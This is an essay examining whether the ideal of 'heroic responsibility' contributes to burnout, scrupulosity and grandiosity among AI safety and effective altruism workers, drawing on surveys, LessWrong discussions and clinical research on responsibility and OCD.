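An evaluator who keeps asking whether anyone has acted on her report may wear herself out, even if she does her colleagues no harm. Dixon-Luinenburg guessed in 2014 that if average people took up heroic responsibility, 99 per cent of them would quit within a year. Many people in AI safety now say they have burned out. But many of them also expect a catastrophe soon, live from one short grant to the next, or work long hours, and any of these could exhaust someone who had never heard of heroic responsibility.

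### How the ethos could wear people out

Someone who has made humanity's survival her job never reaches a point where the work is done, because the danger will still be there tomorrow. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, quotes a survey respondent who wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". If the lack of a finishing point causes burnout, people whose tasks come to an end, such as plumbers, should find it easier to stop work than people with open-ended aims, even when both work the same hours.

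A researcher also can't control whether she succeeds. She may have the best year of her career while AI companies build dangerous models faster than she can study them. Under role responsibility she could still take some satisfaction in her work, but by Harry's standard even her best efforts are no excuse. She may come to feel that nothing she does has any effect, which is part of what burnout means. A weekly survey could test this by checking whether researchers feel worse after bad news they had no part in, such as the release of a powerful new model. The effect should be strongest among those who hold themselves most responsible. The nearest evidence is a modest link between giving up goals easily and feeling less stress, but most of those studies can't show which comes first.

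Rest can begin to feel like neglect. Anna Salamon of CFAR wrote that over twelve years she had talked to a few hundred people who were coming to take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, and that some of them lost the ability to enjoy a beach or an evening with friends. She imagined one who goes to the beach because it is on her to-do list, since a good effective altruist plans not to burn out. If guilt stops people from recovering, someone who feels negligent during a week's holiday should come back more tired than a colleague who enjoyed the same week off.

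Finally, people may take strain as proof of effort. Neither Harry nor Yudkowsky recommends this, but a researcher may wait decades to learn whether her work helped, while she can notice her tiredness every day and show it to others. One LessWrong reader feared that staying relaxed and then doing badly would look like not caring about colleagues, and half believed that visible suffering earned the right to be lazy. An experimenter could test this by offering people two methods they know to be equally effective. Those who measure effort by strain should prefer the more unpleasant one, especially when others are watching.

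These habits could reinforce each other. People normally stop when they are tired, but this researcher takes tiredness as a sign that she is finally working hard enough. She doesn't rest properly, so her work gets worse, and she tries to make up for it with longer hours. Another survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating".

### What people blame

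Rodriguez blames something close to the ethos. While hosting the 80,000 Hours podcast, she said that she sprints, crashes, and berates herself for not squeezing out a few more hours a week. She traced this partly to a feeling that she might be one of the few people who can make a difference, which she called "a bit of a saviour complex". She thinks she is really playing a modest part, and that a few extra hours won't determine whether things go well. But her employer tells people to be more ambitious, and she suspects this creates expectations that later make her feel guilty. She also admitted she partly wants people to admire how hard she works.

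In *Sam's Shortform*, a LessWrong user blames their distress on the belief in catastrophe. For about a year from March 2023, Sam grew increasingly anxious that AI would cause human extinction. Sam still recommends taking personal responsibility for preventing extinction, but tells anyone in acute crisis to put getting well first, because "you aren't of use to anyone if you are self-destructing" and others will carry on the work. Sam now feels depressed when not acting and anxious when acting, but the anxiety is about tasks like preparing presentations rather than the end of the world.

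The most direct accusation against heroic responsibility comes from a LessWrong reader writing about a friendship rather than a job. A friend was threatening suicide and telling him it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He called heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in that situation, and got out only by deciding that he had helped plenty and that her life was hers to fix. He wasn't sure whether he would have got out sooner if he had never heard of the idea, but thought it quite possible. Another reader gave the usual reply that heroic responsibility is a choice, but a third pointed out that Harry's "no matter what" makes no exception for pressure from a friend.

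*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, describes a summer residency at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area office shared by people from many AI safety organisations. One resident arrived well connected and almost certain about making a major life change to join the field, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a conventional career. According to the post, workload alone was probably not responsible. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people talk about AI at lunch, at parties, and at home with housemates who work on it. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even when they don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. The resident might explain it differently.

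A man in Philadelphia had the opposite problem. After campaigning for a while, he had returned to his ordinary job, where hardly anyone understood his worries. He found it "crazymaking" to think about AI safety at all, though he had cared about poverty and animal welfare without feeling this bad. If both are right about the cause, a newcomer can suffer from having too many colleagues around or too few.

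None of these people mainly blames long hours or insecure funding, but they aren't a representative sample. A researcher who left when her grant ran out has less reason to describe her feelings on a forum about AI. People who know the ethos well may also readily blame it for a bad year, whether or not it was the cause.

### How common is burnout?

The newest survey is by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, discussed the results with Rodriguez in July 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Respondents worked on existential risks such as AI, on factory farming, or on building the effective altruism movement, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but the typical respondent reported six psychological difficulties. Some 68 per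 cent had trouble switching off after work, 59 per cent had some experience of burnout and 56 per cent felt guilt. Just over half said such problems harmed their effectiveness at least moderately.

We can't tell from these figures what share of the field is burned out. Greenberg gave no response rate, and people who are struggling may have been more likely to answer. If a third of the field were burned out and those people were three times as likely to respond, they would give 60 per cent of the answers. The survey could also understate burnout, since it would probably have missed people who burned out and left. Greenberg said that "burnout" could mean a loss of motivation or being too stressed to function, which is broader than the usual definition.

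*2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 people, but it can't provide a rate either, because the organisers wanted to hear from people who were already struggling and removed four respondents who weren't. Of the 322 who said what they could use support with, 158 (49 per cent) chose burnout, 212 anxiety and 194 depression. Guilt was not on the list, and no more than about 2 per cent wrote it in. When Greenberg's survey listed guilt as an option five years later, more than half chose it. The groups differed, but some of the gap is probably because people tick problems that they wouldn't have thought to mention.

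Six people in the 2021 survey had trouble finding a therapist who accepted their values or whom they could trust. Some had met professionals who considered it pathological to want to do as much good as possible. Those professionals' opinion also supports blaming the ethos, although a therapist who meets only unhappy effective altruists may overestimate how often those values are the cause.

Distress rates are also high in work that hardly anyone thinks will save the world. A commenter on the EA Forum used an AI model to collect figures from academia and compared them with Greenberg's.

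| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% find it difficult | 78% of doctoral students rank work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of Australian doctoral students, frequently |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Thinking of leaving | 45%, or of cutting back | 51% of postdocs, because of mental health concerns related to work |

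The questions are too different for the table to show which group is worse off. The commenter argued that people in AI safety may like to attribute their distress to the importance of their work, when the cause could be poor boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status, as in other ambitious professions.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that academics have low pay, little job security and too few posts for the number of graduates, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are just as distressed, the commenter reasoned, the threat of catastrophe must be adding to their distress. The first commenter doubted that AI safety jobs were so secure. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine AI safety fellowships, 21.5 per cent had done at least one other. The MATS mentoring programme tracked 18 former fellows and found that five months after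 their funded extension ended, about three were unemployed and about three had jobs at established organisations. Many of these fellowships last about three months, whereas a postdoc's contract usually runs for a year or more. Job insecurity could therefore help explain the distress, but this evidence doesn't rule out fear of catastrophe as another cause.

Neither survey measured how responsible people felt for the outcome, so neither can isolate the effect of the ethos. A better study would ask several hundred new fellows on arrival how responsible they feel, what hours they work, how long their contracts last and how likely they think a catastrophe is. It would then measure burnout a year later, including among those who had left. If the fellows who felt most responsible burned out more often than others with similar hours, contracts and estimates of the risk, the case against heroic responsibility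 would be much stronger.

### Pain as a measure of effort

In "Pain is not the unit of Effort", alkjash argues against the belief that strain proves effort. When he studied mathematics as a child, his mother brought him a snack and suggested a break if he looked tired. If he smiled for too long, she assumed he could work harder and added hours. At university he knew students who took eight courses instead of the recommended five and competed loudly over who was suffering most.

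The writer alkjash imagines a crowd throwing themselves at the closed doors of houses. He asks a man with a bloody shoulder why he doesn't try the doorknob, and the man answers in tears that he is trying as hard as he can. People who measure effort by pain don't hear "try harder" as advice to look for a better method. When alkjash said it to a friend, the friend took it as an accusation that he couldn't bear enough pain. Yudkowsky wanted his readers to find better methods, but those who measure effort by pain will take his essays as an instruction to endure more of it.

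The essay offers two beliefs as antidotes, that if something hurts you are probably doing it wrong, and that you aren't trying your best if you're not happy. Richard Ngo objected that elite athletes go through a great deal of pain, and thought intellectual work might also have gains that people could reach only by painful means, such as giving up weekends or annoying colleagues by demanding higher standards. He asked what could justify the claim that it is *never* worth trading happiness for a burst of productivity. alkjash conceded that the antidotes had weaker support than his main claim and said he had partly meant them to jolt people out of a damaging habit. Salamon thought that members of LessWrong shouldn't promote beliefs as true just because they are useful, since people might then be afraid to say that a friend works exceedingly hard and well while being very unhappy. She preferred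 to turn the antidotes into questions people could ask themselves.

Greenberg also uses athletes as an example, but to argue for rest, since nobody prepares for the Olympics by pushing her body to its limit every day. He and Ngo can both be right, because athletes accept pain in some sessions and also plan their recovery. A runner who judged her training by how much it hurt would soon get injured. Another reader explained why pain can still seem like a good guide. A sensible person discards any plan that is both more painful and less effective than another. Among the plans that remain, the more effective ones hurt more, but someone who chooses plans *because* they hurt will also pick ones that are painful and useless.

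*Pain is the unit of Effort* soon appeared as a reply. In the discussion below it, alkjash agreed that pain can be a reasonable measure of one kind of effort, and compared the difference between the two essays to the difference between a desperate and an extraordinary effort. A commenter there described the opposite of a burnout spiral. He said that when he is less anxious, he hesitates less and performs better, which makes him even less anxious.

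It is unclear how many people need the essay. One reader had never heard anyone seriously recommend pain, and used to hide the ordinary discomforts of a challenge because people took them as a sign of bad life choices. alkjash replied that his own friends were mostly Asian Americans who had gone to top universities. Another reader called the essay's view privileged, because someone who works fifteen hours a day to keep a family housed and fed can't study in the evening without pain. Perhaps the most useful advice is in a comment by alkjash, who said he now plans to work for two 25-minute periods instead of working until he feels tired. This also gives an endless project a daily stopping point.

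### Leaving the emergency

Valentine, who had been involved in CFAR's workshops, wrote an essay in late 2022 for LessWrong readers who were terrified of AI and wanted a way out. When he was at his worst, in 2015 and 2016, even how CFAR dealt with its rubbish seemed to him to bear on humanity's survival. He often found this thrilling, but he broke down before he could stop.

In Valentine's account, the thought of doom prepares the body to fight or run away. Neither would help, so the body stays alarmed, and frightened people use the energy to think harder about AI. This distracts them from the fear without removing its cause, so they do it again, much as an alcoholic has another drink. He says that he isn't denying the danger, but that if your heart is pounding when your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, your body is reacting as if it did. He advises pausing for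 a few seconds whenever the thoughts return, noticing your feet and your breath, and gradually letting yourself feel the fear. He rejects the ethos more completely than alkjash does, because he thinks that frightened people who try harder make the danger worse.

Several readers replied that they expected AI to kill everyone and felt nothing like what Valentine described. They had a good case, since he wrote as if everyone who was terrified had the same hidden pain. He also made his theory hard to disprove by attributing the question "what about the real AI problem?" to the addiction. Ngo objected to Valentine's all-or-nothing choice between staying drunk and getting sober. He thought people still coming to terms with their fears had done almost all the good work in history, and that waiting to heal first could itself become a trap. Valentine denied that people had to resolve every trauma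 first. But he did claim, without giving evidence, that there was basically no point in people working on AI risk until they had dissolved this particular one, or at least learned to catch it and stop it from taking over.

One reader tested the rule about minutes with a puzzle. A person is locked in a room without water, and the door has a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one per second would take almost 28 hours, so the person should start immediately. Another reader answered that this calls for steady work and that a racing heart won't help, which is a sensible version of Valentine's point. A third proposed giving the same research problem to an alarmed group and a calm one to see which made more progress.

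The essay reached some of the people it was written for. One reader had spiralled badly in 2018 and wished it had existed then. Another had escaped the fear while rarely examining it directly. He found it more useful to become socially secure elsewhere, because his standing among friends had depended on being someone who worried about AI. But a third reader, who had some clients outside the field partly to stay grounded, felt awful skimming the essay and thought it told frightened people not to trust themselves.

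### Can ownership protect people?

Defenders of heroic responsibility can point out that helplessness is also exhausting. Some of Greenberg's respondents said that their anxiety fell once they began to work on the problem, even in a small way, and a couple complained that the survey didn't let them say the work had improved their mental health. He compared this to behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people return to activities they used to value. But the treatment asks patients to do things like seeing their friends, which is very different from taking responsibility for the fate of humanity. People whose mental health got worse because of the work were also more likely to have left the field before the survey.

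"Ownership" can mean having a say in how you work or being answerable for the results. The owner of the car dealership has both, since she answers for the advertisements and can replace Bob. A newcomer who takes responsibility for humanity's survival becomes answerable for decisions by companies and governments that she can't influence, and gains no more control over her own work. She may have very little control if she is a junior researcher whose manager hasn't made clear what he wants. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports that several residents were surprised by unclear expectations and poor communication from senior colleagues. Clearer instructions and more say over her work might help a junior researcher whatever she believes about responsibility. To find out whether answerability protects people from burnout, researchers would have to compare people with the same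 control over their work who hold themselves answerable to different degrees.

Sharing a problem might also help. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled that people who handled the same issue at different organisations used to meet regularly to compare what they were seeing. They met to solve technical problems, but he later noticed that he no longer felt he carried the issue alone. Someone in such a group can still check that the work gets done, and only has to give up Harry's insistence that nobody else is responsible.

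Rodriguez has found a way to limit what she holds herself responsible for. She divides the possible futures into those where AI was never a threat, those where nothing could have prevented disaster, and those where people's efforts make a difference. She lets herself feel sad about the hopeless futures, then works as if she were in the last group, where she expects to play only a part in the outcome.

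## Scrupulosity: when responsibility has no limit

Rodriguez can decide what she will take responsibility for and feel better for it. Other people who do the same feel better until bedtime, then wonder whether they were being honest or just wanted an excuse.

Guilt is often useful. A researcher who forgets to send a colleague some data feels bad, sends it, apologises and stops thinking about it. A scrupulous researcher also sends the data and apologises, but then she rereads her apology to check that it was sincere, and writes again the next day. She still may not be ill. Clinicians diagnose obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) when obsessions (unwanted thoughts that keep coming back) or compulsions (acts a person feels driven to repeat) cause marked distress, take up a lot of time or disrupt the person's life. According to *Imagery Rescripting on Guilt-Inducing Memories in OCD*, about 1.2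 per cent of people have OCD, and 2.3 per cent have it at some point in their lives.

If HPMOR's readers have OCD at the same rate as everyone else, about 1,200 of every 100,000 would have it even if the novel had never hurt anyone. Finding some tormented readers is therefore poor evidence that the novel caused their torment. It's also impossible to diagnose a stranger from a forum comment.

### Harry's definition and the clinical one

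In the 1990s, a group of OCD researchers found the word "responsibility" too ambiguous and agreed to use it for the belief that you have "power which is pivotal to bring about or prevent subjectively crucial negative outcomes" (Salkovskis, 1999, *Understanding and treating obsessive-compulsive disorder*). A person with this belief feels that she must prevent these outcomes, which may be real events, such as a fire, or purely moral ones, such as having had a sinful thought.

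Harry's speech comes closest to this when he blames Hermione for harm she merely fails to prevent. In the *English questionnaire*, a set of questions about obsessive beliefs, people rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that "not preventing harm is as bad as causing harm". Another item is that they should try to prevent even very unlikely harm "at any cost", much like Harry's "no matter what". Wroe and Salkovskis, in *Causing harm and allowing harm*, studied such beliefs in 42 obsessional patients, 25 anxious people and 53 people with neither problem. *Are Responsibility Beliefs* (2015) cites their work as evidence that people with OCD tend to see failing to prevent harm as morally equivalent to causing it.

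Harry also wants the girls safe "permanently", and people with OCD often hold themselves to standards for finishing a task that nobody could meet.

Inflated responsibility is a belief about how much power you have, which can be false, whereas heroic responsibility is a commitment. Hermione can commit to stopping the bullies while knowing that she may fail. The two also concern different outcomes. Harry cares whether anyone gets hurt, which other people can check, not whether Hermione's thoughts are pure.

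They also differ in whether another person can take on some of the responsibility. People with OCD often ask for reassurance, which in Salkovskis's view lets them share or dilute their responsibility. Harry forbids this. Telling Professor McGonagall might at least let an anxious Hermione sleep, but he tells Hermione that she is still the one responsible for what happens, not McGonagall.

*Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* distinguishes inflated responsibility, which concerns events that may still happen, from self-blame, which people use to explain why something bad has happened. Its definition of inflated responsibility also covers people who take on too much responsibility for bringing about good outcomes. Defenders of heroic responsibility often argue that it is about what to do next rather than blame for the past. That is good advice, but it doesn't distinguish their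 idea from inflated responsibility.

The questionnaire would be hard to use on effective altruists. A consequentialist could agree very strongly that failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it because that is her considered ethical view. She would get a high score even if she were cheerful and had no disorder.

### Why reassurance doesn't last

At least 90 per cent of people have intrusive thoughts, and researchers couldn't tell ordinary ones from obsessions by their content. Salkovskis concluded that people with OCD differ in how they interpret such thoughts.

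Suppose the woman who felt guilty about an afternoon at the beach suddenly thinks that people will die because she rested. Many people would find the thought unpleasant and carry on with their afternoon. If she takes it only as a sign of danger, she will feel anxious. In Salkovskis's theory, the obsessional pattern starts when she takes it to mean that she may be responsible for the deaths, or for preventing them. She feels worse and starts to watch for similar thoughts, so she has more of them. To get rid of the feeling, she adds up the hours in her work diary or asks a colleague whether she is doing enough. He says yes, and she relaxes. But she has treated the thought as a real accusation by answering it, so the next time it comes she is more inclined to believe it and needs to ask again.

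In 1976 Jack Rachman and two colleagues provoked the urge to check in 12 people who checked compulsively. When the participants checked, their anxiety fell at once. When the experimenters asked them not to check, it fell by a similar amount within an hour. People who always check never learn that their anxiety would also fall if they waited.

A person who worries about having left the stove on will know by evening whether the house has burned down. Salkovskis points out that many obsessional fears, such as the fear of burning in hell for a blasphemous thought, concern events too far in the future to be checked this way. Fear of extinction is similar, since the woman on the beach may wait decades to learn whether humanity survives, and even then she won't know whether her afternoon there affected the outcome.

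According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, Rachman later argued that people check compulsively only when they believe they are personally responsible for preventing harm and are unsure whether their efforts have removed it. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* adds evidence from computer simulations, in which underestimating one's ability to prevent harm could produce compulsive behaviour. Heroic responsibility meets the first condition, and trying to do the impossible meets the second, since someone who sees no route to a solution can't be confident that she has made anyone safer. If the theory is right, the two ideas together put a susceptible person at more risk than either alone, but nobody has tested this on Yudkowsky's readers.

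Salkovskis thinks reassurance only feeds patients' fears, so he doesn't try to talk them out of them. If a man who keeps checking his locks wants a promise that nobody will burgle him, the therapist says he can promise only that the man will go on suffering if he goes on checking. The therapist then offers two theories of the man's problem. Either his house is in danger, or he worries a great deal about danger and reacts in ways that make the worry worse. The man has spent years acting on the first theory, so the therapist asks him to try the second for three months.

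A therapist could therefore treat the woman on the beach without deciding whether AI will kill everyone. Her fear for humanity may be well founded, but she needs to find out whether adding up her hours at night protects anybody. She could keep her values, which might reassure the effective altruists who couldn't find a therapist willing to accept theirs.

### Contracts for a locked door

Lopatka (1994), in *Responsibility in obsessive compulsive disorder*, tested whether changing people's sense of responsibility changes their urge to check. She received 423 phone calls and ended up with 30 participants who met the criteria for OCD. Many of the callers she turned away checked things repeatedly, but only occasionally or without much effect on their lives.

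She visited the participants at home and gave them tasks that would normally make them check, such as locking a door and walking away, or turning the stove on and off and going into the next room. Each person did the tasks under several written contracts. In one, the experimenter accepted all the blame for anything that went wrong and agreed to pay for any damage. In another, the participant accepted both. Under a third, the participant was to treat the task as usual. Afterwards, the participants rated their reactions from 0 to 100.

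| Average rating | Experimenter responsible | As usual | Participant responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | 16 | 59 | 90 |
| Urge to check | 35 | 69 | 80 |
| Discomfort | 26 | 60 | 72 |
| Likelihood of something bad | 26 | 54 | 60 |
| Likelihood of criticism | 17 | 56 | 74 |

In *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking* (Lopatka and Rachman, 1995), taking responsibility away from participants roughly halved their urge to check, a drop of about 1.3 standard deviations. Adding responsibility raised the urge by only about 0.4 standard deviations. In a group this small, that increase and the rise in discomfort could both have been chance, though participants did expect more criticism and feel more panic. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that relieving people of responsibility helps them than that burdening them does harm. Participants also knew what each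 contract was for, and Lopatka recorded the urges they reported, not how much they checked.

People rated something bad as about half as likely to happen when somebody else would answer for it, even though a signature can't make a stove less likely to start a fire. Lopatka had predicted no change. A newcomer's estimate of the danger from AI might likewise depend partly on how responsible she feels for it, although I would not infer that from the stove ratings alone.

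Other researchers had 77 people sort capsules into bottles and watched what they did. Some had more personal influence over the outcome, some faced more serious consequences, some had both and some had neither. Serious consequences alone made people hesitate, but people made changes only when they also had influence. A newcomer to AI risk hears that AI may kill everyone, and then hears from people who hold the ethos that she can influence the outcome.

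Arntz, Voncken and Goosen (2007), in *Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, gave a sorting task to people with OCD, people with other anxiety disorders and people with neither. In each group, some people had high responsibility for the result and others had low responsibility. The people with OCD who had high responsibility checked more and reported more OCD-like experiences than every other group. So the same responsibility seems to affect some people much more than others.

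Feeling responsible doesn't always make people anxious. In *An experimental manipulation of responsibility in children*, 81 children did a sorting task, and those who felt more responsible took longer, hesitated more and checked more, but were no more anxious. For a job that matters, some extra checking may be what you want. Simply Psychology's *Experimental Investigation of Responsibility, Reassurance & Compulsive Checking in OCD* describes mixed findings on anxiety, doubt and checking across such experiments. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes an experiment in which people wanted more reassurance when both responsibility and threat were high, so it's unclear which of the two caused this.

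*The Specificity of Inflated Responsibility Beliefs to OCD* (Pozza and Dettore, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 22 survey studies with 8,541 participants. People with OCD scored 1.13 standard deviations higher on inflated responsibility than healthy people, so the average patient would score above roughly 87 per cent of healthy people. People with OCD also scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than people with anxiety disorders, but studies that found no gap may have gone unpublished. A broader analysis of 58 studies found that inflated responsibility had a correlation of 0.43 with obsessive-compulsive symptoms and 0.33 with depression. It may therefore be common to many kinds of distress. All of these studies compared people at one point in time, so inflated responsibility could as easily be a result of the distress as a cause.

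### A friendship, and two anxious readers

A LessWrong reader came to call heroic responsibility toxic because of a friend who repeatedly threatened suicide. With these threats, she was telling him that he had what clinicians call "pivotal power" over whether she lived. He also noticed that staying in the situation wasn't helping her.

Anyone can take a threat of suicide seriously without becoming the only safeguard. A friend can call emergency services or a crisis line, and involve people trained to help. He can't control another person's life, and nobody should tell him that he can. But a literal reader of Harry's speech would conclude that the friend is just as responsible after making the call, because someone else being in charge isn't an excuse.

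One reader instead takes heroic responsibility only for things they care about enough, and accepts that there are things they wouldn't do even to save someone who was threatening suicide and blaming them. They think it is fine to care about oneself. This is a healthy attitude, but it is least useful to people with an inflated sense of responsibility, who need it most but are likely to feel that caring about themselves is itself wrong.

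In 2014 two LessWrong readers who both thought about heroic responsibility in terms of their own anxiety came to opposite conclusions. The first disliked it. He argued that telling someone like him that he is responsible for something doesn't tell him whether he may hand it to somebody else, or whether the people officially in charge can't act or just don't know that they should. He preferred the principle of subsidiarity, which says that the person best placed to solve a problem should deal with it and that others should support that person unless he or she can't do it. He thought people often fail to act because they can't tell when the system is about to fail or what to do if it does, and rarely because they don't feel responsible.

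The second reader said that Hermione's kind of responsibility would have driven him mad, and that he had given it up at about her age. He had found that institutions often don't solve the problems people report to them, so anyone who trusts them to will be constantly disappointed. But he also thought taking too much responsibility was irresponsible, in the same class as complete negligence. He had learned to use institutions where they helped, and to solve a problem that mattered to him without feeling that he had to fix the whole system first.

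The two readers may have needed different things. The first wanted to know where his responsibility stopped, while the second wanted permission to stop relying on people who kept letting him down. Both cared about the bullied girls, and both would probably have told McGonagall and then checked whether she had acted. A rule that anxious people should avoid heroic responsibility would have suited the first reader but deprived the second of something that kept him sane.

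### Keeping the aim without the guilt

Soares wrote a series of blog posts called "Replacing Guilt" for people who drive themselves with obligation. He still wants them to face everything they find intolerable in the world and refuse to tolerate it, but to act because they want the world to be different, not because they would otherwise be bad people.

Much of his advice is about work that never ends. People who treat rest as a reward for finishing such work will never rest, so he describes work, rest and health as ongoing activities that each need a share of their time. He tells readers to work as hard as they can over a long period, not in the moment. Because the problem is practically infinite compared with what one person can do, he advises them to pick the best action available without asking how good it is in absolute terms. They can feel cold resolve about the state of the world and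 then enjoy a picnic. He treats even staying in bed and ignoring email as just another action, with advantages and drawbacks, and sometimes it is what a person needs.

Some experimental evidence supports giving up guilt as a motive. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* describes a study in which researchers made some people feel guilty and others anxious, then asked them about events such as a burglary. The guilty group thought the events more likely and more severe, and were less satisfied with their own efforts to prevent them. If guilt has the same effect on a newcomer, it will make the danger seem greater and her work seem worse, giving her more reason to feel guilty.

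Soares also weakens half of the clinical definition, because a person who accepts that her contribution is tiny beside the problem can hardly believe that her power is pivotal. He keeps the other half, since she still feels she must prevent an outcome that she refuses to tolerate. A scrupulous reader can also turn nearly anything into a new obligation. If she is told to choose the best available action, she may spend the picnic wondering whether a picnic was the best one, and advice to rest in proportion may lead her to start measuring the proportions. If she rereads the series whenever she feels guilty and the relief lasts an evening, she is using it much as the woman on the beach used her colleague.

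A critic on LessWrong traced the problem to people comparing the state of the world to an emergency in which a stranger is drowning or trapped under a car, and there is always another stranger after him. The critic agreed with most of Soares's advice but thought it incompatible with this analogy, since the right response to a drowning man is to jump in at once. The critic rejected the analogy because he thought anyone who tried to live that way would become either cripplingly scrupulous or totally indifferent.

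I think he was right about the comparison, though distant deaths are just as real. Lifeguards, who deal with drowning for a living, cover one stretch of beach for one shift and go home when someone relieves them. Without those limits they would soon be too tired to save anybody. Soares tells people to rest, but he leaves them to decide for themselves what they are responsible for and when to stop, and scrupulous people can't trust their own judgment about that.

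Many people also worry that they will stop caring if they stop feeling guilty. Salkovskis's patients similarly fear that treatment will make them careless or dirty. He asks them whether they have found it easier to become more obsessional or less, and they all say more. He then promises to help them become more obsessional again if they end up too careless, an offer no patient had taken up when he wrote the paper.

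### Choosing problems, and choosing readers

The usual defence of heroic responsibility is that you have it only for problems you choose. This answers Wei Dai's question about scope and would help many conscientious people, since a researcher who has chosen alignment doesn't have to feel guilty about malaria. But for a scrupulous reader, declining a problem may feel like causing the harm, so she may not feel free to decline. And if the one problem she takes on is the survival of humanity, choosing only one does little to limit her responsibility.

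She would do better to choose a task with an end, such as testing one model by March, sending the results to the person who decides on its release, and asking once, a week later, whether he has read them. She still finds out whether her report achieved anything, which is the useful part of Harry's advice, but she decides how often to check before she feels the urge to.

Writers can't easily direct the message to those who need it. Scott Alexander had pointed out that a lot of advice is terrible for at least some of the people who hear it, and a reader in the 2014 discussion applied this to Harry's speech. The reader recommended a definite plan for anyone prone to anxiety, because improving an existing plan is easier than inventing one under pressure.

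People are also bad at judging which advice is meant for them. Salkovskis observes that intrusive thoughts bother people most when they go against what those people value, so thoughts of violence upset gentle people and thoughts of carelessness upset careful ones. If the same is true of essays, a reader who is stung by the charge that she leaves the world's problems to others may be among those who least need to hear it, while someone who does leave them to others feels no discomfort. She would learn more from remembering what she did the last time someone told her that a job she had finished was fine. Harry's speech may do her good if she believed them and went home, but she probably needs different advice if she went back to check four times.

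## Grandiosity and closed groups

A grandiose person is sure that the world depends on him, unlike a scrupulous person, who fears that she has failed it. He is hard to argue out of this because a few people really have mattered that much, and many of them looked unqualified beforehand. Albert Einstein, for example, was a patent examiner without a doctorate at the start of 1905.

You can reasonably think that you *may* matter enormously, but it is a mistake to be surer of it than your evidence allows, or to treat it as a reason for other people to give you their money and obedience.

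### Permission to attempt great things

In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that nobody needs status or permission to attempt something great. He wrote it as an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when he was starting his Harry Potter fan fiction novel, HPMOR. A masked visitor, plainly Yudkowsky from 2014, tells him that the novel will have more reviews than any of the other 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. The younger Yudkowsky gives success on that scale a 10 per cent chance. Pat Modesto, a stranger who knows Harry Potter fan fiction well, thinks 0.1 per cent would be generous.

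Pat starts with the 500,000 stories, then dismisses 90 per cent of them as rubbish and 90 per cent of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000. If Yudkowsky can reach the top tenth of those, he has one chance in 500, and competition from other websites lowers it to about one in 1,000. Yudkowsky thinks the number of rivals hardly matters, because he has read the best of them and can see how good they are. He gets his own figure by imagining bets. He would happily risk $1 to win $20 if the novel succeeded. He would be nervous about risking $4 to win $1 if it failed, so he settles in between, at nine to one against.

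Pat then asks what Yudkowsky has ever written that would justify such odds. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks Pat is asking him to prove that he already has the standing to attempt something so ambitious. The masked visitor says that most people instinctively feel you need a certain status before you may reach for a higher one, and that when somebody breaks this rule, they look for reasons he is bound to fail.

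A second critic, Maude, does this with AI. She first says that researchers are already covering the alignment problem. When that fails, she suggests that funders have studied it and found it unimportant, and then that they plan to deal with it later. She has no evidence for any of these claims, but each would mean that respectable people hadn't missed anything.

The later growth of the field shows that Maude was wrong. But someone can be right that the experts are ignoring a danger and still overrate their own ability to do anything about it. Noticing a neglected problem is much easier than solving it, and MIRI's own main line of research had largely failed by 2020.

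Yudkowsky also complains that Pat keeps making him think about himself when he should be thinking about the book. A juggler who stops to ask whether she is any good will drop the balls. Focusing on the work is sound advice and a good remedy for grandiosity, since someone absorbed in a problem isn't wondering about his place in history. But the masked visitor goes further and suggests spending a day avoiding any thought that won't have helped if you succeed. Thoughts about giving up never help in the cases where you succeed, so the rule also excludes the warnings that a failing project needs. Following it for a day would do little harm, but it would do a good deal of harm if the head of an organisation lived by it.

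### The case for modesty

Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a review of the book that the dialogue supplements, loosely defines epistemic modesty as reluctance to believe that you know better than the average person. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, admires the book and says he too has long been obsessed with its central question of when, if ever, you may act as if you know better than the leading experts.

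Pat's simplest argument is that being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky answers that a critic can say this to anyone, including people who are right, so it doesn't help tell the two apart. That is correct, but his own reply, that critics are objecting to a person's lack of status, has the same weakness, because anyone whose plan is doubted can use it. One reader imagined Alice telling Bob that the Earth is flat. When Bob asks for evidence, Alice says he is only objecting because he thinks she lacks the status to make claims about the cosmos.

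Yudkowsky warns of this danger in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the same book. He writes that sloppy thinkers will find broken institutions whenever they look for them, and compares this to being blind.

HPMOR's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, after he knew the novel had succeeded, and he admits that in 2010 he wouldn't have put a number on its chances. Suppose a thousand writers each privately gave themselves a 10 per cent chance and one succeeded. Pat would have been right about the group as a whole, but the writer who succeeded would be the one to publish an essay about it. Yudkowsky replies that we know the odds of a lottery exactly, whereas Pat made his up, so an unexpected success should make Pat doubt his method. It should certainly raise Pat's expectations for Yudkowsky's next novel, but it is little evidence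 about anybody else's.

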